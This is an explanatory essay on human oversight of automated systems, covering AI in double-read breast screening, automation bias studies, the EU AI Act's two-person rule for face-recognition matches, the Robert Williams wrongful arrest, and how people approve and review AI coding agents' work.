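In double reading, two people examine the same mammogram, and a discussion or a third reader settles disagreements. The United States mostly uses one reader and other countries mostly use two, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, neither reader knows what the other decided. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second reader sees the first reader's opinion, so the check is primed, like most of the nurses' double checks. Some programmes discuss only the images on which readers disagree, while others discuss every image that either reader flagged.

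In German breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a head radiologist joins them to discuss any that either one flags. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women through this screening in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. For every thousand women, the radiologists discussed the mammograms of 118, recalled 42 and found cancer in six, so the discussion removed most of the false alarms.

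Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per thousand women than single reading. They warn that double reading can also produce more false alarms, whereas *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* credits it with lowering recalls. Both can be true, because two readers flag more women than one does, and the number recalled depends on how many of those flags are dismissed in discussion. In an Irish programme described by Health Imaging, radiologists discussed more than 2,500 women on whom the readers had disagreed, and 60 per cent needed no further tests.

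The main drawback of having two radiologists read each mammogram is the staff time it takes. Britain has 30 per cent fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Two readers also miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives the German programme's detection rate for 2011 to 2016 as 70 to 72 per cent. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one, tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. Lång and colleagues note that in 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers, the earlier mammogram showed highly suspicious signs.

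AI can replace one of the two readers, decide how many people read an image, or act as a safety net by prompting another look at an image a radiologist has called normal. A large study has tested each role, but only the study in which AI decided the number of readers was randomised.

### AI as one of the two readers

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report on ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at Sankt Göran. Two radiologists and an AI program read every mammogram without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's scores and markings in front of them. The researchers could then work out how many cancers the hospital would have found with different combinations of first readers:

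| Who reads first | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist and the AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, with 4 per cent fewer recalls. The study didn't assign women at random, but it's fairly trustworthy because it compared readers on the same women. Two radiologists still decided whom to recall when the AI was assessed alone, so that result is less radical than it looks.

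The size of the gain depended partly on the threshold the researchers chose for the AI. They set it beforehand so that, on older mammograms, the AI and one radiologist found 2 per cent more cancers than two radiologists. A lower threshold would have caught more cancers and sent more healthy women to the discussion. The study also missed any cancer that neither the AI nor a radiologist flagged, so it can't show what share of cancers each combination overlooked.

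Every radiologist in the study also read alongside another radiologist. In the Berlin experiments, people's effort depended on who they thought was checking with them, so a radiologist whose only partner is a program might read differently. Sankt Göran has used one radiologist with AI in routine screening since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023).

### AI that decides how many people look

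The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned women in Skåne to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, according to Lång and colleagues, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The readers could see the score from the start. On images scoring 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but readers looked at the marks only after reading the image without them. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1 per cent unless the program's flag was an obvious false alarm.

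Earlier studies had found that 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers detected at screening were in the top tenth of scores. At MASAI's detection rate, about one woman in 20 in that tenth would have cancer, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 among the rest. The second reader therefore read the scans most likely to show cancer. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44 per cent fewer than the 83,231 in the other group.

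*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. That difference could easily be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 per cent worse, and narrowly succeeded, since the margin of uncertainty ran from a 35 per cent reduction in interval cancers to an 18 per cent increase. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups.

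Screening also detected more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per thousand against 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. It caught 80.5 per cent of all cancers found in that group, compared with 73.8 per cent in the other. But detecting 1.4 more cancers per thousand at screening reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per thousand. Even a 35 per cent reduction in interval cancers would have been only 0.6 per thousand, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been found then, at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm. The European organisation takes the more hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

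MASAI is good evidence that most mammograms don't need a second human reader if a program selects the right tenth to get one. The trial can't separate the effect of this selection from the effects of the program's scores and marks. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists reading a batch with more cancers may unconsciously change how readily they flag a mammogram. MASAI also used a single reading centre with 16 radiologists, one make of X-ray machine and one version of the program.

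### AI that reopens a normal result

The German study, PRAIM, used software that tagged more than half of the images as normal before anyone opened them. The software also picked out the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, but alerted radiologists only if they called one of these images normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The alert can't replace the radiologist's first look because it appears only afterwards.

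Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds on 1,077. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses (0.8 per thousand women screened). Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per thousand with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were about the same.

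The adjustment matters because the 119 radiologists chose, image by image, whether to use the AI software. Some used it for the images tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which had better tools for difficult cases. This put more of the cancers in the comparison group, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for it. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The direction of the correction makes sense, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

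About 60% of the extra cancers (one per thousand) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cases never become dangerous, and treating those does the woman no good.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Experiments on individual readings are more worrying. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was right, radiologists at each level of experience chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the most experienced about 46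 per cent.

These were commission errors, since the radiologists had the image in front of them. But the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so the gap includes help from the right ones as well as harm from the wrong ones. Choosing an exact grade is also harder than deciding whether to recall someone.

Experience may protect people better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63 per cent. With so few readers, the study can't overturn Dratsch and colleagues' result, but it makes it less certain that automation bias generally affects people at "every level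 of experience".

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. The ten readers' cases included 14 mammograms on which a commercial AI program had missed the cancer. The median reader caught 71 per cent of these cancers unaided and 39 per cent six weeks later when using the program. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error when their aid failed to report an event.

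Eye trackers showed that readers' gaze rested on these images for slightly less time, 0.54 seconds per fixation instead of 0.56. Such a small difference can hardly explain all of a 32-percentage-point fall. Readers may have looked at a cancer and still missed it, as the students did with cracked circuit boards.

The readers also overruled some of the program's marks. They correctly cleared 39 per cent of the normal mammograms it had wrongly marked when they had its help, and 21 per cent without it. The marks came with scores, and a low score may have reassured them. Since they recalled fewer women in both sets with the program's help, part of the loss may have occurred because they were more willing to call any image normal.

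### Flags from a machine and flags from a colleague

In the discussion stage, radiologists seem to lean the other way. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, looked at what the Stockholm panels did with flags from different readers:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
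| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Two radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI, yet the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. When two radiologists had flagged an image and the AI had not, the panels recalled 360 women, more than half of the group, and 351 of them did not have cancer. The panels could see the AI's scores, so they were giving those scores less weight than the results seem to justify.

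This doesn't prove that they mistrusted the AI. The researchers point out that the signs it picked up may have been less obvious to a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* The important number is how many of the 1,800 women whose AI flags the panels dismissed had cancer after all, and in 2025 the researchers were still waiting for the follow-up.

Warren and colleagues had that information for a British study because they used old mammograms, mostly from 2016, and knew what had happened to the women since. They took about 45,600 cases from two London screening centres, replaced the second reader with a Google program, and had 22 professional readers discuss and settle the disputed cases in pairs. Before the discussion, the AI and the first reader between them had flagged 32 per cent of the interval cancers and 34 per cent of the cancers found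 at the next screening. Two human readers had flagged 15 and 13 per cent. After the discussion, the figures were about 9 and 8 per cent with the AI and 6 per cent for each type without it, so the discussion had removed nearly all of the AI's potential to find cancers earlier.

The pairs overruled the AI on 2,307 women who did not have cancer and 93 who did, so they were right about 25 times for each time they were wrong. Some of the 93 errors are understandable, because in 36 of the 84 cases where researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. The pairs could also compare earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't use. A panel that accepted every AI flag would have found more cancers early, but would also have recalled thousands of healthy women.

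The extra disputes also take time. Replacing the second reader cut first and second readings by 46 per cent, but discussions rose by 142 per cent at one centre and 22 per cent at the other. Counting a discussion as five readings, Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36 to 44 per cent.

A smaller French study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), tested whether readers treat an AI's mistakes differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists read mammograms that either an AI program or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they would correct a mistake were about twice as high when the AI had made it. Telling them who had read first raised the correction rate from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent. Some of the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, such as boxes around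 large, harmless calcium deposits. The final decisions were still less accurate after an AI reading than after a radiologist's (80.8 against 85.0 per cent), because the program raised so many false alarms.

Radiologists may defer to AI when they read alone and see its suggestion first, and resist it when they know a case is disputed. That would fit these results, but the experiments also differ in their software, images and stakes, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

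Another option is to take a different kind of image instead of debating the same mammogram. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the design of the randomised ScreenTrustMRI trial, which offered places to women whose mammograms the radiologists had called normal but whose AI scores were among the highest 6.9 per cent. Half had an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the scan. MRI can show tumours that are invisible on a mammogram, so it is less likely to miss the same tumours as the radiologists.

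### How biased readings can still find more cancers

Skitka's students did better overall with their aid although it made them worse at catching what it missed, and a screening programme can gain from AI in the same way. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 70 per cent of cancers. An AI program marks 80 cancers out of 100 and misses 20. With the program's help, the radiologist finds 85 per cent of the marked cancers but only 40 per cent of the others:

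| | Found alone | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cancers the AI marks | 56 | 68 |
| 20 cancers the AI misses | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 70 | 76 |

In this example, automation bias makes the radiologist miss six cancers they would have found alone, but the program's marks help them find 12 they would have missed. At these rates, the radiologist would do better without the program only if it missed more than a third of cancers. Experiments on automation bias have to include many AI errors to measure their effect. The AI was wrong on 30 per cent of Dratsch and colleagues' main set and missed 14 of the 40 cancers in Chen's. Those studies show how AI errors affect radiologists, while MASAI shows the overall result of using an AI that is usually right.

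The large studies also limited the effect of any one biased reading. In MASAI, radiologists looked at each image before seeing the AI's marks, and a second radiologist also read the riskiest tenth. In PRAIM, alerts appeared after the radiologist had made a decision, but normal tags appeared before. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that these tags may exploit automation bias to reduce false alarms. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged images and 30 seconds on images with neither a tag nor an alert. They still found 20 cancers among the tagged images.

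The better total does not help the six women in the table whose cancers the radiologist would have found alone. A programme can try to reduce such misses while still using the AI, for instance by hiding the AI's output until the radiologist has recorded an opinion.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

In ordinary double reading, two radiologists must examine every image, and either can send it to a discussion. When AI replaces one reader, or a low AI score leads to a single reading, only one radiologist must examine the image. If that radiologist calls it normal and the woman has cancer, the radiologist must explain why, having seen the image and been able to act on it. The hospital must also explain why nobody else looked, because it chose the system and the threshold.

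A safety net keeps two readers and adds a record of the alerts they rejected. PRAIM's radiologists rejected 1,156. If a woman whose alert was rejected later develops cancer, she can ask why a radiologist dismissed a warning that marked the spot. Members of a panel that overrules an AI flag could face the same question. Their decision will look bad in hindsight, even though the London pairs were usually right to overrule the AI. Fear of having to defend such decisions could lead panels to recall more women than they should.

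The hardest case is an image that no person reads. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as though the software alone had cleared every tagged image. Radiologists would have had 57 per cent fewer images to read, and the programme would still have detected about 17 per cent more cancers than without AI. But it would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the tagged images. Only the people who had chosen and supplied the software could answer for those misses, because no radiologist would have read the images.

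Cost may push programmes that way. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, which modelled British screening, found that replacing both readers with AI was probably the most cost-effective choice. Adding AI to two human readers gave the largest health benefit but was not worth its cost by the usual British standard. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI may replace double reading, and they list the legal implications among the open questions.

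### Counting what everyone missed

Breast screening has an advantage over hospital wards and cockpits because many missed cancers are eventually discovered. A woman with an interval cancer goes to a doctor, the diagnosis enters a cancer registry, and researchers can look up who read her mammogram. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls the interval cancer rate a key indicator of programme quality.

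A hospital needs records of past cases to set an AI program's threshold without guessing, as the researchers in Stockholm and London did, and to notice when performance slips. In the London study, the AI arrangement found about 6 percentage points fewer cancers than two human readers on images from Siemens machines, which had supplied only 0.9 per cent of the program's training images. That estimate is based on 35 cancers, and the difference may be due to chance. Still, Warren and colleagues note that a software upgrade to an X-ray machine has changed an AI program's performance before.

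Counting interval cancers takes years. The MASAI trial screened its last women in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026, by which time a hospital may have replaced the software several times. Programme totals can also hide a decline in the radiologists' own skill. MASAI's radiologists kept practising unaided because they rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI, but radiologists who use AI every day will not get that practice.

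England launched a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Programmes that adopt AI permanently could use randomisation, as MASAI did, to keep a small share of sessions free of AI. This would show whether their radiologists still find as many cancers unaided as they used to.

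## The European rule that two people must confirm a face match

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires two people to confirm a match for some uses of face recognition. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Breast-screening programmes, by contrast, can choose how many people read an image.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge borrowers. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The supplier must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

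Paragraph 5 adds a condition for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database, usually at a distance and without their taking part. For example, a stadium's cameras might compare everyone at the gate with photographs of banned fans. If the system matches a man in the queue to one of the photographs, staff may not turn him away until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" the match. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is the person in their passport.

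On paper, the rule divides oversight more clearly than most workplaces do. Both people can see the two faces and have a duty to compare them, and either can protect the person being checked by refusing to confirm the match.

### What "separately" leaves open

The Act does not define "separately". The natural reading is that each person compares the faces and reaches their own conclusion, so a supervisor who countersigns a colleague's report would not count. But paragraph 5 does not bar the second person from seeing the first one's answer, and both will normally know that the system has reported a match.

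The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, as saying that the two people may work for the same organisation or different ones, and that one may be the system's operator. The recital adds that it could be enough for the system's log to record both verifications automatically. Such a log can show that two people pressed a button, but not that either of them looked at the match. It does identify who confirmed what, which may help, because people in the Berlin experiments checked more carefully when they expected feedback on their own results.

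The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. These authorities are among the most likely to run face searches, and their mistakes can lead to arrest or deportation. Another article of the Act still forbids police from making a legally harmful decision based solely on a face search of recorded footage, but it does not require a second person to check the match.

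Paragraph 5 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then will come under the rule only if its design later changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

### Averaging separate opinions

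The best evidence for the rule comes from Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They gave 184 people the same 20 pairs of photographs, chosen to be very hard to judge. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. Participants rated each pair from +3 (strong support for the same person) to −3 (strong support for different people).

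Fifty-seven of the participants were forensic examiners, who compare faces for use in court. Another 30 were reviewers, who are trained to make quicker comparisons that give police leads. The rest were 13 "superrecognizers", who have an unusual natural talent for faces, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing one person would get a higher rating than a pair showing two. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

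| Group | Typical score alone | Typical score after averaging several people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 0.93 | 1.0 with four people |
| Reviewers | 0.87 | 0.93 with two, 0.98 with ten |
| Superrecognizers | 0.83 | 0.98 with two, 1.0 with three |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 0.94 with seven |
| Students | 0.68 | 0.88 with ten |

Two reviewers together therefore did about as well as one examiner, but ten students together did not. Individuals varied widely, and every specialist group included at least one person who did worse than the typical student. Averaging people's judgments protects against relying on one such person.

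Phillips and colleagues gave four algorithms the same test. The oldest, from 2015, scored 0.68, and the best, from 2017, scored 0.96. When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's, the typical score was 1.0, significantly better than two examiners together. Averaging an examiner's ratings with the 2015 algorithm's gave no improvement over the examiner alone. The researchers suggest that people and machines have different weaknesses, so a good algorithm is less likely than a second examiner to miss what the first examiner missed.

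An examiner and an algorithm that together score perfectly on 20 pairs may still err on others. The specialists had three months to finish, while a guard at a stadium gate has seconds. Nobody in the study saw anyone else's answer before giving their own. NIST, the American standards institute where Phillips works, noted that forensic laboratories were not combining examiners and algorithms in this way in real cases.

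The EU rule requires both checkers to confirm a match and does not average their ratings. If one checker would give a pair +3 and the other −1, the average favours a match, but under paragraph 5 the second checker's refusal blocks it. The algorithm's report starts the process, but its score has no formal weight after that.

*Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) found that combining two partners' judgments helps less as the gap in their accuracy grows, so adding a poor checker to an excellent algorithm can make the result worse.

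### Looking at a face after the machine has answered

Under paragraph 5, people check faces that a machine has already matched. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how knowing about an earlier decision affects people's judgments. They gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label on each pair reading "same person" or "different people", supposedly the decision of a computer or of another person. The researchers swapped the labels between two versions of the booklet, so each pair was labelled "same person" in one version and "different people" in the other.

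Volunteers wrongly called a pair of different people a match 19 per cent of the time with no label, 25 per cent with a "same person" label and 17 per cent with a "different people" label. They could tell faces apart about as well with a label as without one, but the label changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match.

A decision attributed to a person swayed volunteers as much as one attributed to a computer, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. A checker who hears that a colleague has already confirmed the match will probably lean towards confirming it too, so hiding only the machine's answer would not be enough.

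These figures give a rough idea of what a second confirmation is worth. Suppose each checker knows that the system has reported a match and performs like Howard and colleagues' volunteers:

| Who must confirm | False matches confirmed, per 100 | True matches confirmed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 25 | 72 |
| Two people whose answers are independent | 6 | 52 |
| Two people whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 | 16 | 62 |

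The second person prevents many wrongful actions but also blocks many correct ones. If half the reported matches were false, about 73 in 100 decisions would be right on every line. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to people after a match. Letting a banned fan into a stadium, for example, usually does less harm than jailing the wrong man.

One strict checker, working alone, could also trade some true matches for fewer false confirmations. In the standard statistical model of such judgments, which Howard and colleagues also used, a single volunteer who demanded a closer resemblance could get down to 16 false confirmations and still confirm about 59 true matches. That is nearly as good as two people with correlated answers. To get down to 6 false confirmations, the lone checker would confirm fewer than 40 true matches, compared with 52 for two independent people. Most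 of the second person's value therefore depends on the rule's requirement that the two people check separately.

Making people answer before they see the machine's answer does not fully solve the problem. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They gave an answer, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and could then change their own. They knew that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Its help raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, but they would have done much better by always agreeing with it. On the few pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31 to 45 per cent after they saw its answer.

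They were overruling the machine, but often in the wrong cases. Carragher and Hancock (2022) had found the same pattern in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*. Their participants often failed to correct the system even when it erred only on pairs that more than 89 per cent of people got right unaided.

False matches may also be rarer in real use than in most experiments. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite earlier work in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly half of the mismatched pairs when only a tenth of all pairs were mismatches. In their own experiments, a tenth of the pairs were mismatches and the advice came from a real algorithm that got every pair right. People who saw only the algorithm's decision were more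 biased towards answering "match", and more overconfident on hard pairs, than people who saw its similarity score.

If a supplier displays the confidence score, it can change how similar the faces look to the person checking them. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, researchers randomly assigned high, medium and low confidence scores to suspects' faces, and participants thought the face with the high score looked most like the culprit. A score can still help checkers who treat it as a reason to look harder at doubtful cases.

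The Act's requirement of competence should help more with accuracy than with bias. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* describes a test that imitates the lists of candidates a face search produces. Superrecognizers scored 76 per cent on it, forensic examiners 69 and students 46. But in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, people leaned towards the decision of a fictional superrecognizer however good they were at recognizing faces. Being aware of automation bias also gives people little protection against it, as Skitka's lessons for students showed.

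*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that how well people catch false matches depends on the face-matching algorithm and its security configuration. A stricter configuration should produce fewer false matches, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot because the two faces look more alike.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Kashmir Hill described the investigation in the *New York Times* article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). An image examiner with the Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's camera through a face recognition system, then sent Detroit's police a report with the driving-licence photograph of a man named Robert Williams. The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification.

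The Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a set of six and showed the set to a security contractor, who had watched the shop's recording but had not seen the theft itself. She picked Williams. Prosecutors approved the case, and in January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, an officer told him, "The computer must have gotten it wrong," according to Privacy SOS.

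The contractor was comparing the same recording with a face that software had selected for its resemblance to the thief, so her choice was not the second opinion it appeared to be. An innocent man who looks enough like the thief to come up in the search will often be the best likeness among six photographs. Schecker (2026), in slides on face recognition cases, describes another mistaken match that an eyewitness then "confirmed" from a pack of photographs.

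The detectives had the power to stop the case and the duty to investigate it. The report clearly stated that they needed more evidence. They could have asked Williams where he had been. He later found a video he had posted from his car at about the time of the theft. An alibi is a much better check than another look at the photographs, because it doesn't depend on how much two men look alike.

Paragraph 5 might not have protected Williams. The contractor would not have counted as one of the two checkers, since she had no authority over the case. But two trained officers could each have compared the photographs and made the same mistake. A European police force might not even need two checkers if national law invoked the exception. Detroit adopted a different remedy in 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or on a photo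 line-up that directly follows one.

### When a score is already the decision

A person took every formal step against Williams, but the software had largely determined who the suspect was. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a case about a loan.

EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it rests solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as when the person has given explicit consent. A German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions.

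The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank could point to the employee who had signed it, and the agency could say it had decided nothing. The woman would then have no way to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

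The judgment makes the agency responsible for a decision that someone else announced. It does not define what counts as "strongly", and it does not directly govern police face searches, which come under a separate EU law. But its reasoning is awkward for any organisation whose staff confirm whatever a system reports. If two people sign off on a decision but both rely on the same match, the decision may not be a human one.

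A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the staff are rubber-stamping matches, because they should often agree with an accurate system. How often they reject wrong matches would be more revealing.

### A real check or a cover

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, thinks laws of this kind do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee official algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do this job, and that the promise of a human check lets governments adopt faulty or contentious systems without dealing with the faults. The overseer may also take the blame when something goes wrong, as the operator of Uber's test car did.

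The Act's drafters took the opposite view, and their recital justifies the second person by the serious consequences of a wrong match (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The specialists in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, were more guarded. They thought oversight could work if the people doing it had enough training and authority and understood AI well enough to know when to question it, but they did not consider it a complete safeguard. The legal scholar Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts much of the evidence that overseers are unreliable and concludes that institutions should plan for their failures, partly by having several people decide together.

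Green's first claim fits the experiments in which untrained people see a machine's answer and then judge its work. It fits less well with Phillips and colleagues' study, in which the examiners answered separately and were very good at the task. Under Paragraph 5, organisations could end up with either arrangement, depending on how they interpret "separately". Green's claim that oversight rules provide cover is harder to test, because that would require comparing what agencies buy and use with and without such rules, which can't be done from the 41 policies.

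Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public would then have a say. For a face recognition system, part of that evidence would be easy to collect. The agency could plant false matches among the true ones, as researchers have done with medication errors, and count how many both people confirmed.

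## AI agents and the people who approve and review their work

Many software teams require a colleague to approve each code change before it goes live, a rule much like the one for face matches. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, now write many of these changes. People approve an agent's actions while it works and review the result afterwards, and a second AI program often reviews it too.

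Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to make the checkout page faster. The page looks up every price each time it loads, so the agent changes the code to keep a copy of the prices and refresh it once an hour. But the shop's sales start at noon. If the last refresh was at 11:40, customers will pay the pre-sale prices until 12:40.

The engineer knows when sales start but did not think to mention it. The agent asks her permission to edit a file and run the tests, and she agrees because neither request looks risky. The tests pass because none of them changes a price. An automated reviewer finds no bugs. A colleague reads the changed lines, sees the clean results and approves. After the release, the team that runs the service sees a faster page and no errors, and a customer is the first to notice anything wrong.

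| Who or what | What they can see | What they are there to check | How they can stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer who set the task | The agent's requests and messages, and all the code | That the change does what the shop needs | Refuse a request, interrupt the agent or discard its work |
| The automated reviewer | The changed lines | Bugs in those lines | Post a warning, which people may ignore |
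| The colleague who reviews | The changed lines, the test results and the automated review | That the change is sound | Withhold approval |
| The team that runs the service | Speed, errors and complaints after release | That the service works | Undo the release |

Everyone listed in the table had the power to stop the change. The engineer knew about the noon sales, and her colleague could see the words "one hour", but nobody connected the two facts. She also expected the review to catch whatever she missed while approving requests, and he assumed she had watched the agent work.

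### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code, a coding agent from the American AI company Anthropic, asks by default for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, puts the approval rate at 93 per cent.

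An approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people review requests. If 5 requests in 100 were harmful, a careful user might reject those 5 and 2 harmless ones. A user who rejected 7 at random would have the same approval rate but let nearly all the harmful ones through.

In early 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models. According to Resilient Cyber, about 20 per cent of the time, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, at a rate of about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions, according to notes on the study by jc-aiwiki.

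Users may have switched from approving an agent's actions in advance to interrupting it when needed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says they step in when something seems unusual. An approval request makes a user stop before the agent acts, whereas an interruption depends on the user noticing a problem unprompted, perhaps after the agent has caused some damage. The pilots and Uber's test operator found this kind of monitoring hard.

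A higher interruption rate also doesn't prove that people are catching more errors. Users also interrupt an agent to add a detail or because they have changed their minds, and users who don't reject any actions in advance have more actions left to interrupt. People who go on to use a product 750 times may also have differed from other users at the start.

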